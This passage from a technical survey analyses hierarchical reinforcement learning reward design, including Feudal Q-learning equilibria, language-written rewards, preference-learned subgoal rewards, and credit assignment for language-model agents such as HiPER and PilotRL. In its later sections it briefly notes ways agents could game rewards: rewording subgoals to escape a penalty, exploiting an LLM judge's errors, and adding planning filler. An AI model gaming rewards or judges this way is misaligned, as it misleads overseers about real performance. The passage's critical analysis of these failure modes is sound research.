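In the game that Manenti and Iannelli use to interpret the final pair of policies, each level has a *rational reaction set*, which contains every pair of value functions in which that level responds optimally to the other:

$$D^{\text{up}} = \{(Q^{\text{up}},Q^{\text{low}}) : Q^{\text{up}} = \mathcal{T}_{Q^{\text{low}}}Q^{\text{up}}\}, \qquad D^{\text{low}} = \{(Q^{\text{up}},Q^{\text{low}}) : Q^{\text{low}} = \mathcal{T}_{Q^{\text{up}}}Q^{\text{low}}\}$$

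The operator $\mathcal{T}$ recalculates each value as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next choice, given the other level's policy. If this leaves every value unchanged, the values are optimal against that policy.

A pair in both sets is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither level can do better by changing its policy alone. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits first, choosing the policy that gives it the highest return after the follower responds optimally. If the upper level is the leader, the Stackelberg equilibrium is the pair in $D^{\text{low}}$ with the highest upper-level values.

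The paper claims that Feudal Q-learning finds a pair that is both a Nash and a Stackelberg equilibrium. The Nash part follows directly if the values converge as the theorem states. The Stackelberg part relies on a step that fails in general. According to the proof, the leader's best commitment must also be a best reply, because there is only one set of optimal upper-level values for a given lower level. But the best commitment can differ from the best reply even when there is only one best reply.

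A variation on the two-door room shows the difference. The upper level's first subgoal is always "leave the room", and leaving by either door achieves it. The lower level gets a reward of 1 for each subgoal it reaches, and its choice of door also depends on its expected reward in the next interval. Discounting is negligible.

Beyond the near door, the upper level can choose a coin or a locked cupboard as the next subgoal. The lower level always reaches the coin, which gives a task reward of 2, but never reaches the cupboard. Beyond the far door, the only subgoal is a chest worth 10, which the lower level reaches half the time.

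| Upper level's plan beyond the near door | Lower level's next reward: near / far door | Door it chooses | Expected task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the coin | 1 / 0.5 | Near | 2 |
| Name the cupboard | 0 / 0.5 | Far | 5 |

The coin plan is a Nash equilibrium. Once the agent is through the near door, the upper level does better by choosing the coin than the cupboard, and the lower level does better by using the near door because an easy subgoal follows. But the upper level would earn more by committing to the cupboard, since the lower level would then use the far door. That commitment is not a best reply, because if the agent did come through the near door, the upper level would do better by choosing the coin.

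Q-learning finds the coin plan. Beyond the near door, it chooses the coin because 2 is more than 0, but it does not account for how this choice affects the lower level's earlier decision. The upper level is then rational in that it responds well to the current lower level, but it misses 3 points that it could gain by shaping the lower level's behaviour.

The same example shows a gap in the convergence proof. To show that the upper level settles, Manenti and Iannelli need its recalculated values to lie closer together than the values it started with. This holds when the lower level's policy is fixed, and the proof reuses the argument for that case. At this stage, however, the lower level has already adapted to the upper level. If the upper level's preference shifts slightly from the coin to the cupboard, the lower level changes doors and the value of the first decision jumps from 2 to 5. With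 a smooth policy, the value changes steeply instead of jumping, which can still violate the condition. Learning does converge in this example, because the coin is better than the cupboard whichever door the lower level prefers, but the general theorem needs a further argument or a stronger assumption.

A designer can avoid both problems by ending the lower level's return at the end of each interval. The lower level's best policy then no longer depends on later subgoals, so once it has learned, the upper level faces a fixed problem and the upper level's best commitment is also its best reply. However, the lower level stops preparing for the next subgoal, so a robot might reach a doorway at a speed or angle that makes the next turn difficult. In the room, the lower level's return would also no longer favor the far door, so the upper level could get the expected reward of 5 only if it could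 set that door as a subgoal.

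## Turn human instructions and preferences into upper-level rewards

In the corridor and the two-door room, the task reward covered everything the designer wanted. But people often care about which subtasks an agent does and in what order. Someone who sends a robot to deliver food and medical kits may want it to finish delivering one before starting on the other, and to avoid dangerous areas while carrying either. A robot that ignored both preferences could still deliver everything and earn the full task reward.

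### A separate designed reward for each level

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, give this problem a formal definition. The designer has a model of the environment, a finite set of options, and a learning method $\mathcal{A}$ that trains both levels. A fitness function $F$ scores how well the trained policies do what the person wanted. The designer looks for the pair of rewards whose policies score highest:

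$$(r_H^*, r_L^*) = \arg\max_{r_H,\, r_L} F\left(\mathcal{A}(r_H, r_L)\right)$$

The designer has the same problem here as at the start of the report, but must choose two rewards instead of one. The upper-level reward $r_H(o^-, s, o)$ depends on the option that has just ended ($o^-$), the current state ($s$) and the option chosen next ($o$), so it can take the order of subtasks into account. The lower-level reward $r_L(s, o, a)$ depends on the state, the current option and the primitive action ($a$), so it can specify how to carry out a particular subtask.

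When the wishes come as written instructions, the designer keeps the existing rewards and adds a new term to each:

$$r_H = r_{\text{opt}} + \tilde r_H, \qquad r_L = r_p + \tilde r_L$$

Here $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the task reward collected while the option runs, and $r_p$ is the subgoal reward. Both stay the same when the instructions change, so the designer only has to replace the terms marked with a tilde. These terms can use all the inputs of $r_H$ and $r_L$.

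Suppose a robot loses 1 point of reward per step, has just delivered food, and would need four more steps to fetch more food than to fetch a medical kit. A bonus for delivering the same kind of item again makes food the better choice only if it is larger than 4, so the size of the bonus sets how many extra steps the preference is worth. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward is meant to change the best policy. Qian and colleagues found that, in one of their test domains, whether the agent followed the requested order depended heavily on the scale of the reward.

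### What a reward on state and action cannot express

Most earlier methods design a flat reward, $\tilde r_{\text{flat}}(s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and primitive action. Qian and colleagues prove that such a reward cannot express some preferences about the order of subtasks. In their proof, two different subtasks lead to the same state, and the person wants a different continuation after each, but the flat reward for any given action is the same in both cases.

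For example, suppose the robot is at the depot with empty hands. It has delivered one food parcel and one medical kit, and one of each remains. Someone who wants the robot to finish one kind before switching would prefer food next if the last delivery was food, and the other kit if it was a kit. The robot's position, its hands and the remaining items are the same in both cases, but $o^-$ differs, so $r_H$ can distinguish them.

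A second proof concerns how the agent carries out a subtask. Suppose a household robot should stay away from a stool when fetching an egg, but not when fetching an apple. Its hands are empty on the way to the table in both cases, so a flat reward must penalise it for approaching the stool on both trips or on neither.

The gap comes from what the state leaves out, so adding that information to the state can close it, as can adding a second level. If the state includes the last item delivered, a reward on state and action can favour another item of the same kind. If it also includes the current option, the reward can apply the stool rule only to eggs. Qian and colleagues make the first addition, using the pair $(o^-, s)$ as the upper level's state in their semi-Markov problem.

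The proofs also concern expressing a wish exactly, but an agent can obey a wish without a reward that expresses it exactly. For example, a penalty for picking up a medical kit while any food remains depends only on the current state and action. An agent that avoids this penalty delivers all the food and then all the kits, as the person wanted. However, the rule prevents the robot from starting with the kits when they are closer, and it would be wrong if the robot took over from another one that had already started on the kits.

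A *reward machine* supplies the missing memory explicitly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define one in *Reward Machines* as a finite-state machine that specifies the reward and can represent sequences, loops and conditions. Events in the environment move the machine from one state to another, and its current state determines which reward function applies. Three machine states would be enough for the delivery wish: nothing delivered yet, food delivered last, and kit delivered last. In the second state, picking up more food earns a bonus. The agent learns from the environment state and the machine state together, so its reward again depends only on what it can currently observe.

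Because the agent has access to the whole reward machine, it can calculate the reward a recorded step would have earned in each of the other machine states, so one step yields three training transitions. *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023) describes one learning method that uses this counterfactual experience and another that is hierarchical. Qian and colleagues point out that research on reward machines aims mainly at faster learning, and that it remains unclear how easily people can specify one.

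Designers can also enforce an order on subgoals by restricting the upper level's choices. In *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Leung, Shen and colleagues let a designer draw the subgoals as a diagram with arrows between them. In one task, the agent can get a yellow key and open the yellow door, or get a green key and open the green door. The upper level can choose only subgoals that an arrow leads to from its current place in the diagram, and it learns from the task reward which of these to pick.

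In tests with randomly placed goals, this agent needed less experience and collected more reward than an agent trained with a reward machine. But the second agent was flat and not goal-conditioned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagram. A restriction suits rules without exceptions. If the person would give up the preferred order to save 20 steps, the designer needs a reward that can weigh the order against the number of steps.

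### Let a language model write the rewards

Qian and colleagues' method, L2HR (Language to Hierarchical Rewards), uses a language model to write $\tilde r_H$ and $\tilde r_L$ as short programs. The prompt describes the task, the approximate size of the task reward, the code that defines the state, the available options and actions, and the person's wishes. It leaves out the task reward's code, and the model gets no fitness scores. Training has two stages:

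1. The model writes eight lower-level rewards. L2HR discards programs that do not compile or that use unavailable variables. It trains a lower-level policy on the subgoal reward plus each remaining program, and keeps the policies that complete their subtasks often enough.
2. The model writes eight upper-level rewards, which have to pass the same code check. L2HR pairs each one with a lower-level policy from the first stage, trains an upper level on the task reward plus the new program, and returns the pairs that earn enough task reward.

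The lower level finishes training before the upper level starts to learn, so the non-stationarity described in the previous section does not arise. The filters check only that the agent can still do the task, so a program that doesn't match the person's wish can pass both stages.

One generated upper-level program for the delivery preference gives a reward of 5 when the robot has just delivered an item and next goes to get another of the same kind, as long as one remains. This is easy to write because the program takes the previous option as an input. The flat program for the same preference depends on the last delivered item but has no access to it, so the language model used a placeholder of −1 and added a comment that the value would have to come from context. Since −1 doesn't match any item, the robot never receives the bonus.

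A flat program for alternating between apples and eggs fails in a different way. Once any apple has reached the sink, the program treats the last item as an apple for the rest of the episode. It also gives the bonus for any pick-up or put-down action without checking which object the agent is handling.

### Results in three simulated domains

In Rescue World, a robot delivers food and medical supplies. It should finish one kind before switching and avoid hazardous zones while carrying something. In iTHOR, a simulated household, an agent moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. It should alternate between the two and stay away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. In Kitchen, a cook makes a salad and should chop the tomato, then the onion, then the lettuce. Hand-written controllers carry out the cook's subtasks, so only the upper level needs a designed reward.

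OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote eight candidates in each of three trials, 24 per setting. Qian and colleagues compared them with flat rewards that the same model generated and that they also used to train two-level agents. To score the agents, they wrote their own rewards for each wish and counted an agent as expert-level if it earned the maximum. The table gives the percentage of expert-level agents among those that completed the task:

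| Domain | Order of subtasks: flat / hierarchical | How to do them: flat / hierarchical | Both: flat / hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 13% / 77% | 63% / 77% | 13% / 69% |
| iTHOR | 0% / 88% | 0% / 75% | 0% / 63% |
| Kitchen | 10% / 93% | – | 10% / 93% |

These percentages leave out every candidate that failed to compile or to produce an agent that finished the task. The fractions imply that 13 of the 24 hierarchical candidates passed in Rescue World and that nine of these were expert-level on both wishes, which is 69% of those that passed but 38% of all candidates. In Kitchen, 13 of 24 were expert-level, or 54%. The flat rewards produced at most three expert-level agents in Rescue World and one in Kitchen, so hierarchical rewards still have a large advantage. However, a designer can expect to discard nearly half of the hierarchical candidates before checking whether the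 rest follow the instructions.

In iTHOR, agents trained on the generated flat rewards did worse than agents trained without any designed reward, with average total scores of 3.3 and 12.3 respectively. Agents trained on hierarchical rewards averaged 37.7.

Qian and colleagues also trained agents on rewards they had written by hand, and the results help to explain the gap. In Kitchen, both flat and hierarchical hand-written rewards produced expert-level agents every time, because the state shows which ingredients the cook has already chopped. The 10% for generated flat rewards therefore reflects how hard it was for GPT-4o to write the reward program, which had to work out from coordinates which ingredient the cook was handling. A person or a model that is better at programming could close the gap.

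In the other two domains, the hand-written flat rewards never produced an expert-level order, while the hierarchical ones always did. A different flat reward, such as the penalty for picking up kits too early, might have done better. In iTHOR, the hand-written flat reward kept the agent away from the stool, but it also did so on trips for apples.

The experiments did not test a flat reward that takes the previous and current options as inputs. That test would show how much of the advantage comes from the extra information and how much from splitting the reward in two. The hierarchical prompts had another advantage because the researchers had already sorted the preferences by level, whereas the flat prompt combined them in one description.

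Qian and colleagues then recruited 40 people to judge the agents and kept the answers of the 30 who passed attention checks, 15 for each of two domains. Participants read the instructions, watched videos of agents trained with both kinds of reward without knowing which was which, and rated how well each agent followed the instructions from 1 to 5. In Rescue World, the hierarchical agents averaged 4.64 overall and the flat ones 3.46. The difference was largest for the order of deliveries, at 4.76 against 2.42, while the ratings for avoiding hazards were similar for both. In Kitchen, the hierarchical agents were rated 4.47 and the flat ones 1.70.

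The videos, like the scores in the table, came only from agents that completed the task. The researchers also wrote the instructions that participants judged. The ratings are good evidence that non-experts can see the difference, but the study did not test whether non-experts could write instructions that L2HR turns into the right reward.

### Learn the reward from comparisons of subgoals

Some preferences are hard to put into words, but a person may still recognise the better of two subgoals. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *MENTOR*, build the upper-level reward from such judgments. An annotator sees two decisions from the agent's recent experience, each a state and a subgoal with the same final goal, and says which is better or that they are equally good. A network learns a reward $r(s,g,G)$ for choosing subgoal $g$ in state $s$ when the final goal is $G$. The Bradley–Terry model turns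 these rewards into a predicted answer:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r(s_1,g_1,G)}}{e^{r(s_1,g_1,G)} + e^{r(s_2,g_2,G)}}$$

Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 0 and an annotator prefers cell 8 to cell 4 as a subgoal. If the network gives cell 8 a reward of 0.8 and cell 4 a reward of 0.3, it predicts the annotator's preference with a probability of 62%. Training on that preference widens the difference between the two rewards. The upper level then learns from the network's output instead of the task reward.

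Such answers determine only differences between rewards. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the predicted answers unchanged, but it would give the upper level an extra 1 for each decision. If the number of decisions varies between episodes, this could bring back the incentive to collect bonuses in cell 0 before walking to the goal. A designer has to set the constant offset of the reward separately.

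Another problem is that people may favour subgoals close to the final goal, whatever the lower level can do. In the corridor, the learned reward would then be highest for cell 12, even when the agent is in cell 0. MENTOR therefore subtracts a penalty when the subgoal lies beyond a distance $k$:

$$r(s,g,G) - \alpha\max\left(d(s,g) - k,\ 0\right)$$

The distance $d$ is a learned estimate of the number of steps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training pushes it towards 1 for subgoals the lower level failed to reach. The formula resembles HRAC's soft limit, but $k$ grows when the lower level succeeds often and shrinks when it fails often. The weight $\alpha$ is also adaptive, increasing when the upper level exceeds the limit and decreasing otherwise.

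Without comparisons, agents needed an average of 3,522 episodes to reach a 100% success rate. With 10 comparisons every 100 episodes, about 180 in total, they needed 1,820. With 50 comparisons every 25 episodes, about 2,800 in total, they needed 1,406. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first few hundred comparisons.

In most of these experiments, a script supplied the answers. It generally preferred whatever was closer to the goal, and in a maze with four rooms it also considered the route through them. Zhou and colleagues used human answers on two tasks, with one training run each. People disagreed with the script on 10% to 20% of comparisons, and agents trained on their answers learned at a similar speed to those trained on the script's. That is encouraging, but the people were judging progress towards a known goal, so the test provides little evidence about preferences that a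 script could not calculate.

The success rates are also weak evidence about the trained upper level, because MENTOR's lower level completes the task on its own during testing. Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason that errors in the learned reward do not affect final performance. In effect, the comparisons helped choose goals for the lower level to practice on.

### Comparisons as a remedy for a changing lower level

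In *PIPER*, Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024) use comparisons to address non-stationarity. They learn a reward that depends on the state and the subgoal, and replace the old task rewards in the upper level's memory with it. They argue that this eliminates non-stationarity because the learned reward does not depend directly on the lower level's current skill.

PIPER eliminates only part of the problem. A stored transition also records where the agent ended up, and PIPER leaves that state unchanged. In the early corridor episode, the memory would still contain a transition in which choosing cell 4 from cell 0 leads to cell 1.

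In PIPER, a script again replaces people. It compares whole sequences of upper-level decisions and picks the one in which more decisions end near the goal. Early in training, usually neither sequence gets there, so almost every comparison would be a tie. To avoid this, PIPER replaces the final goal with a visited state, as HAC does. It also adds a small multiple of the lower level's value for each subgoal, which steers the upper level toward subgoals the lower level can reach.

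PIPER succeeded more than half the time on difficult robot tasks with sparse rewards, on which most of the other methods made no significant progress. On all tasks except a maze, the lower level also learned from one human demonstration. In the maze, a method with a hand-designed lower level did better than PIPER.

A successor called DIPPER skips the learned reward. Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, train the upper level directly on the comparisons, by raising the probability of the subgoals in the preferred sequence and lowering that of the others. Singh and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. The policy that DIPPER aims for has the form

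$$\mu(g\mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\,r(s,g) + \lambda\left(V_L(s,g) - V_L^*(s,g)\right)\right]\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward that the comparisons imply, $V_L$ is the value of the subgoal for the current lower level, and $V_L^*$ is its value for the best possible one. The weight $\beta$ controls how much the upper level varies its choices, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it avoids subgoals that the lower level has not yet mastered.

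In theory, the second term does not discourage impossible subgoals. No lower level can reach cell 12 from cell 0 in four steps, so with a reward of 1 for arrival, both values are 0 and the penalty disappears. PIPER's simpler term, which uses $V_L$ alone, still favours cell 4 over cell 12. DIPPER has to approximate $V_L^*$ with extra training updates, so its behaviour may differ from the formula. In the experiments, agents with the term did better than agents without it and set subgoals close to the places they reached.

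DIPPER improved on the other methods by up to 40% on robot manipulation tasks and beat the ablated version of PIPER on all four tasks. HAC and two other methods did better than DIPPER in the maze.

Like PIPER, DIPPER uses scripted answers. Singh and colleagues emphasise that a stored answer stays the same when the lower level changes, but the answer can still depend on how well an old lower level performed. Suppose the upper level once chose cells 4, 8 and 12, and a poorly trained lower level got only as far as cell 7. Another time the upper level chose cell 12 three times, and the lower level happened to get there. The script ranks the second sequence higher, and that answer stays in the data after the lower level has improved. A person who judged the plans rather than the results could prefer the first. People might also prefer a route that avoids collisions with walls. The PIPER paper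 acknowledges that the script would miss this preference.

A language model can supply the answers too. In a method described by Klissarov and colleagues, the language model is given a description of the desired behaviour and picks which of two observations fits it better. The Bradley–Terry model then turns these choices into a reward for an option. This makes thousands of comparisons practical, but if the language model consistently misreads the description, the reward will reproduce the error.

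### Rank the requirements by priority

Some work uses "hierarchical" rewards to rank requirements, without an upper level. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) divides a task's requirements into three classes, with safety taking priority over the target and the target over comfort. For a car on a track, safety means never hitting a wall, the target is to complete a lap in time, and comfort includes smooth steering and a suitable speed.

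HPRS builds this order into the reward by multiplying scores. In simplified form, if $S$, $T$ and $C$ are scores between 0 and 1 for safety, target and comfort, the combined score is

$$\Psi = S + S\,T + S\,T\,C$$

Consider a parked car with perfect safety and comfort, and a moving car that is safe and well on its way round the track but uncomfortable:

| Car | $S$ | $T$ | $C$ | Plain sum | HPRS form |
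|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Moving, uncomfortable | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.88 |

The plain sum gives the parked car a higher reward than the moving one. In the product form, comfort counts only to the extent that the car is also safe and making progress, so the moving car scores higher without tuning the weights.

HPRS then uses the combined score as a potential. This preserves the best policy for the underlying sparse reward, which reflects whether the agent has satisfied the task. A comfort score that enters only through the potential therefore cannot make a comfortable policy better than an equally successful uncomfortable one, and can only influence which of them the agent learns. In tests on eight simulated tasks, HPRS learned faster than the methods it was compared with, and its agents ignored comfort when it conflicted with safety or the target.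 Berducci and colleagues also ran the trained policies on small real racing cars.

Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, in *GO4RES*, organise requirements as a tree instead. For a self-parking rover, the top goal branches into goals such as "avoid collisions" and "park in an open spot", and these branch further until a sensor can measure each one. The developer weights every branch, and the program combines the measurements into one reward. The tree makes it easier to trace each part of the reward to a requirement. However, where it adds weighted scores, a good result on a minor goal can still offset a poor one on safety unless the developer sets the weights to prevent it.

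Both methods can train a flat agent, and neither is a way to choose the next subtask. A designer could use either one to combine several wishes in $\tilde r_H$, but for wishes about the order of subtasks, the state would still have to include the previous option or a similar record.

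## Reward language-model agents that set their own subgoals

A language model can plan in words. If its task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, it can set itself the subgoal "find a cup", search the kitchen for several turns and then move on to "clean the cup". In each turn, the model writes text that names an action, and the environment carries it out and returns a new observation. The upper level chooses a sentence instead of a cell number. There is no ready measure of how far the agent is from "clean the cup", so distance-based subgoal rewards and penalties for unreachable subgoals can't be used without a substitute. The same network often serves as both levels, so updating one changes the other.

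Language-model agents usually get feedback late, and often their only reward depends on whether the task succeeded. Deciding which choices deserve that reward is called *credit assignment*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts typical agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the pieces of words from which these models build text). GRPO, a common training method, runs the same task several times and gives every token in a run the same credit, based on how far that run's reward is above or below the group's average. After a failed run, a wrong action in turn 3 and dozens of correct actions after it all get the same negative credit.

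### Separate credit for switching, planning and acting

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, give each kind of decision its own credit. In every turn, a single language model makes three decisions in order:

1. It keeps its current subgoal or switches to a new one.
2. It writes the subgoal, which is a copy of the old one if it chose to keep it.
3. It chooses an action, such as taking a cup from the countertop.

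The subgoals work like options with open-ended names, and the model learns when each one should end. Unlike the workers in feudal reinforcement learning, the lower level gets no reward for reaching its subgoal. The task reward trains all three decisions. It is 10 for success, with small penalties such as 0.1 for output in the wrong format.

HiPER learns two value estimates. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the return to expect in state $s$ when the model is about to write a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the return to expect while it pursues subgoal $o$. If subgoal $o_k$ lasts from turn $b_k$ until the next switch at turn $b_{k+1}$, the basic credit for choosing it is

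$$\delta^{\text{high}}_k = \sum_{t=b_k}^{b_{k+1}-1}\gamma^{t-b_k}r_t + \gamma^{b_{k+1}-b_k}V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k})$$

This is the same kind of advantage that HAAR uses, for an interval of variable length. The basic credit for an action is

$$\delta^{\text{low}}_t = r_t + \gamma V^{\text{next}}_t - V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o_k)$$

where $V^{\text{next}}_t$ is $V^{\text{low}}(s_{t+1},o_k)$ while the subgoal continues and $V^{\text{high}}(s_{t+1})$ on its last turn. In both cases, HiPER also adds the later differences with shrinking weights. For the first decision, let $\beta_t$ be the probability that the model switches, and let $\Delta_t$ be the value of writing a new subgoal now minus the value of continuing with the old one. The credit is

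$$A^{\text{switch}}_t = \begin{cases} (1-\beta_t)\,\Delta_t & \text{if the model switches}\\ -\beta_t\,\Delta_t & \text{if it keeps its subgoal} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent has just picked up a dirty cup and its subgoal is still "find a cup". A new subgoal is worth 7 on average, continuing with the old one is worth 4, and the model switches with probability 0.6. Switching gets a credit of $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, and keeping the old subgoal gets $-0.6 \times 3 = -1.8$. If the model then writes "clean the cup" and ends that subgoal in a state worth 8, the subgoal's basic credit, without discounting, is $8 - 7 = 1$. If it writes "go to the cabinet" and arrives with a dirty cup in a state worth 5, the credit is $5 - 7 = -2$. Walking to the sink gets a credit of 0.4 if it raises the value of pursuing "clean the cup" from 7.5 to 7.9.

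The planning part therefore gets credit for the task reward earned during the subgoal and for any improvement in the agent's prospects by the next switch, but not for completing the subgoal itself. The lower level could also earn credit by ignoring a bad subgoal and cleaning the cup anyway, so the reward doesn't ensure that the subgoal describes what the agent is doing. In the sample runs that Peng and colleagues print, the subgoals and actions do match.

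### What HiPER's results depend on

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on two benchmarks. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. PPO, one of the baselines, learns a value estimate for each step without separating levels. RLOO and GRPO compare whole runs of the same task, and GiGPO also compares actions taken from the same state. The success rates, averaged over three runs, were:

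| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 82.8% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 69.7% | 75.5% | 52.1% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 85.4% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% |

HiPER helped most on tasks with several dependent parts. When the smaller model had to find two objects and put both away, it succeeded 91.3% of the time with HiPER and 76.4% with GiGPO. HiPER also learned faster, with the larger model passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for PPO and GRPO. The smaller model's advantage on WebShop is less certain because HiPER's results varied by about nine points between runs.

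Part of the gain comes from the output format. When Peng and colleagues trained the smaller model with PPO but had it write the same three-part output, its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 68.2% to 81.3%. With GiGPO, the rate rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and with GRPO it changed little. When both methods use this format, HiPER's lead over GiGPO shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.2.

Another part of HiPER's gain comes from a small penalty on the upper level for each turn in which the model keeps its subgoal, meant to stop it from holding one subgoal for the whole episode. With a penalty of 0.3, the smaller model reached 95.3% on ALFWorld. Without the penalty it reached 76.6%, which is below PPO with the same output format. Any penalty between 0.1 and 0.5 gave more than 90%. The baselines did not have this penalty, so the experiments don't show how much the separate credit contributes on its own.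 Measuring that would take a comparison with PPO using the same format and penalty.

The charge may matter because of how HiPER learns its values. HiPER trains $V^{\text{high}}$ only on states where the model wrote a new subgoal, but needs that value in every state to compute the credit for switching. A model that rarely switches provides little data on what switching would achieve. The charge also acts as a time penalty, since shorter episodes have fewer turns to charge for, and this could help for reasons unrelated to planning.

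Unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty for keeping a subgoal can change which policy is best. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 turns, so a model that kept one subgoal throughout could lose almost 15 points, more than the reward for success. A model could avoid the penalty by rewording its subgoal every turn, for example from "find a cup" to "locate a cup". In training, the switching rate rose early and then settled, and the model held subgoals for several turns rather than switching constantly. A designer who uses this penalty should still check whether new subgoals differ in meaning, not just wording.

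Peng and colleagues prove that their credit estimates give the right direction of improvement on average if both value estimates are exact and later differences are reduced only by discounting. Neither condition held in the experiments, and success depended on the quality of the value network. When they paired the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a value network a third its size, success fell to 87.5% on ALFWorld and to 39.3% on the two-object tasks.

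### Value whole turns, then train the words

An earlier method used two levels without any written subgoals. In the design of Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, an upper-level action is everything the model writes in one turn, such as a search for a black queen-sized bed. A lower-level action is a single token. The upper level consists of value estimates for whole turns, and these supply the reward for choosing the words:

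$$Q(s,u) \approx r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \approx \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,u)\right], \qquad A(s,u) = Q(s,u) - V(s)$$

Here $u$ is the text of the turn. Suppose the model buys the right item half the time from the current page, so $V = 0.5$. If a search that includes the colour leads to success 70% of the time, the model gets a reward of 0.2 at the end of that turn, and training makes all the tokens in the turn more likely. If a search without the colour leads to success 40% of the time, the reward is −0.1, and training makes the tokens less likely.

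ArCHer has no reward specifically for planning. If the model writes a plan within a turn, the plan shares the credit for that turn. A turn that only gathers information can still receive a positive reward if the value estimates predict that the information will help later.

ArCHer can reuse old experience more easily than the goal-conditioned methods because its upper-level action is the finished text, whereas theirs is an instruction that a changing lower level still has to carry out. A shop's search engine responds to the same text in the same way, regardless of which version of the model wrote it. The value $V$ does depend on the current model, so ArCHer re-estimates it by having that model write new turns for stored states, without interacting with the environment.

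Zhou and colleagues found that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much experience as methods such as PPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Valuing whole turns also shortens the chain through which a late reward must pass. In one of their tasks, a method that learned values token by token took more than ten days to converge. HiPER shortens the chain further because one subgoal can cover many turns, but it learns only from fresh runs.

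### Train execution before planning

HiPER trains its three decisions together. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, instead train a model in stages. The model writes a plan of several steps, acts, and revises the remaining steps after each observation. The rewards change as training proceeds:

| Stage | What the model practises | What it is paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Following plans written by DeepSeek-V3, a larger model | Correct format, adherence to the plan, task result |
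| 2 | Writing plans | Correct format, task result, plan quality |
| 3 | Planning and acting together | Correct format, task result |

DeepSeek-V3 also supplies most of the scores. It gives 0 to 2 points for adherence and 0 to 2 for the result, with full marks only if the agent finished without detours. For plan quality, it gives 1 to 5 points each for correctness, ease of execution and a consistent format. The reward in each stage is the sum of these components after scaling.

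In stage 2, a plan that looks good but fails can get a higher reward than one that succeeds. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted plan that the judge rates perfect but that fails gets $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$. A plan that completes the task with a detour and scores 7 of 15 quality points gets $1 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 1.83$. Stage 3 removes the quality score, so it can correct a preference for plans that only look good.

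PilotRL averaged 69.6 points across six text-based tasks and three models, compared with 64.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded format and result but used no explicit plan. With the same total amount of training, leaving out stage 1 or stage 2 lowered the score by about three points, and leaving out stage 3 lowered it by about two. Training on all the rewards at once gave 67.3. Teaching planning before execution gave 68.5, so the order made only a small difference.

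Lu and colleagues also compared their single model with a separate planner and executor, which averaged 65.7, or 3.9 points lower. But the separate models skipped the joint third stage. A single model that also skipped it averaged 67.8, so sharing one network accounts for only about half of the gap.

The larger weakness is that DeepSeek-V3 wrote the first plans, simulated the environments, gave the training rewards and judged the final tests. A model that learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's errors would raise both its reward and its published score. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of passing on the judge's biases. This weakness affects the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning less than most of the other comparisons, because that baseline also trained on DeepSeek-V3's judgments.

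A similar order can emerge without stages. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined eight models learning to solve mathematical and visual problems. They labelled a token as planning if it belonged to a phrase of three to five words that guides the solution, such as "let's try a different approach", and labelled all other tokens as execution. To find the planning phrases, they grouped phrases with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions.

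Early in training, the models' uncertainty about execution tokens fell quickly. It then levelled off, while planning phrases became more varied, accuracy rose and solutions grew longer. Wang and colleagues conclude that models first become reliable at procedures such as arithmetic, then improve mainly by planning better. In stronger models, the first phase was short or absent. Mistakes in strategy also fell more than other mistakes, based on GPT-4o's classification of the failed solutions.

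Their method, HICRA, therefore gives extra credit to planning tokens. If $A$ is the credit that GRPO would give, a planning token gets

$$A^{\text{plan}} = A + 0.2\,|A|$$

When half of the attempts succeed, $A$ is 0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. A planning token then gets 0.6 or −0.4, so a phrase that is equally common in successes and failures still averages +0.1. The planning part is therefore rewarded for correct answers and, slightly, for planning language that doesn't affect the answer. The extra reward encourages the model to try new strategies but could also encourage filler.

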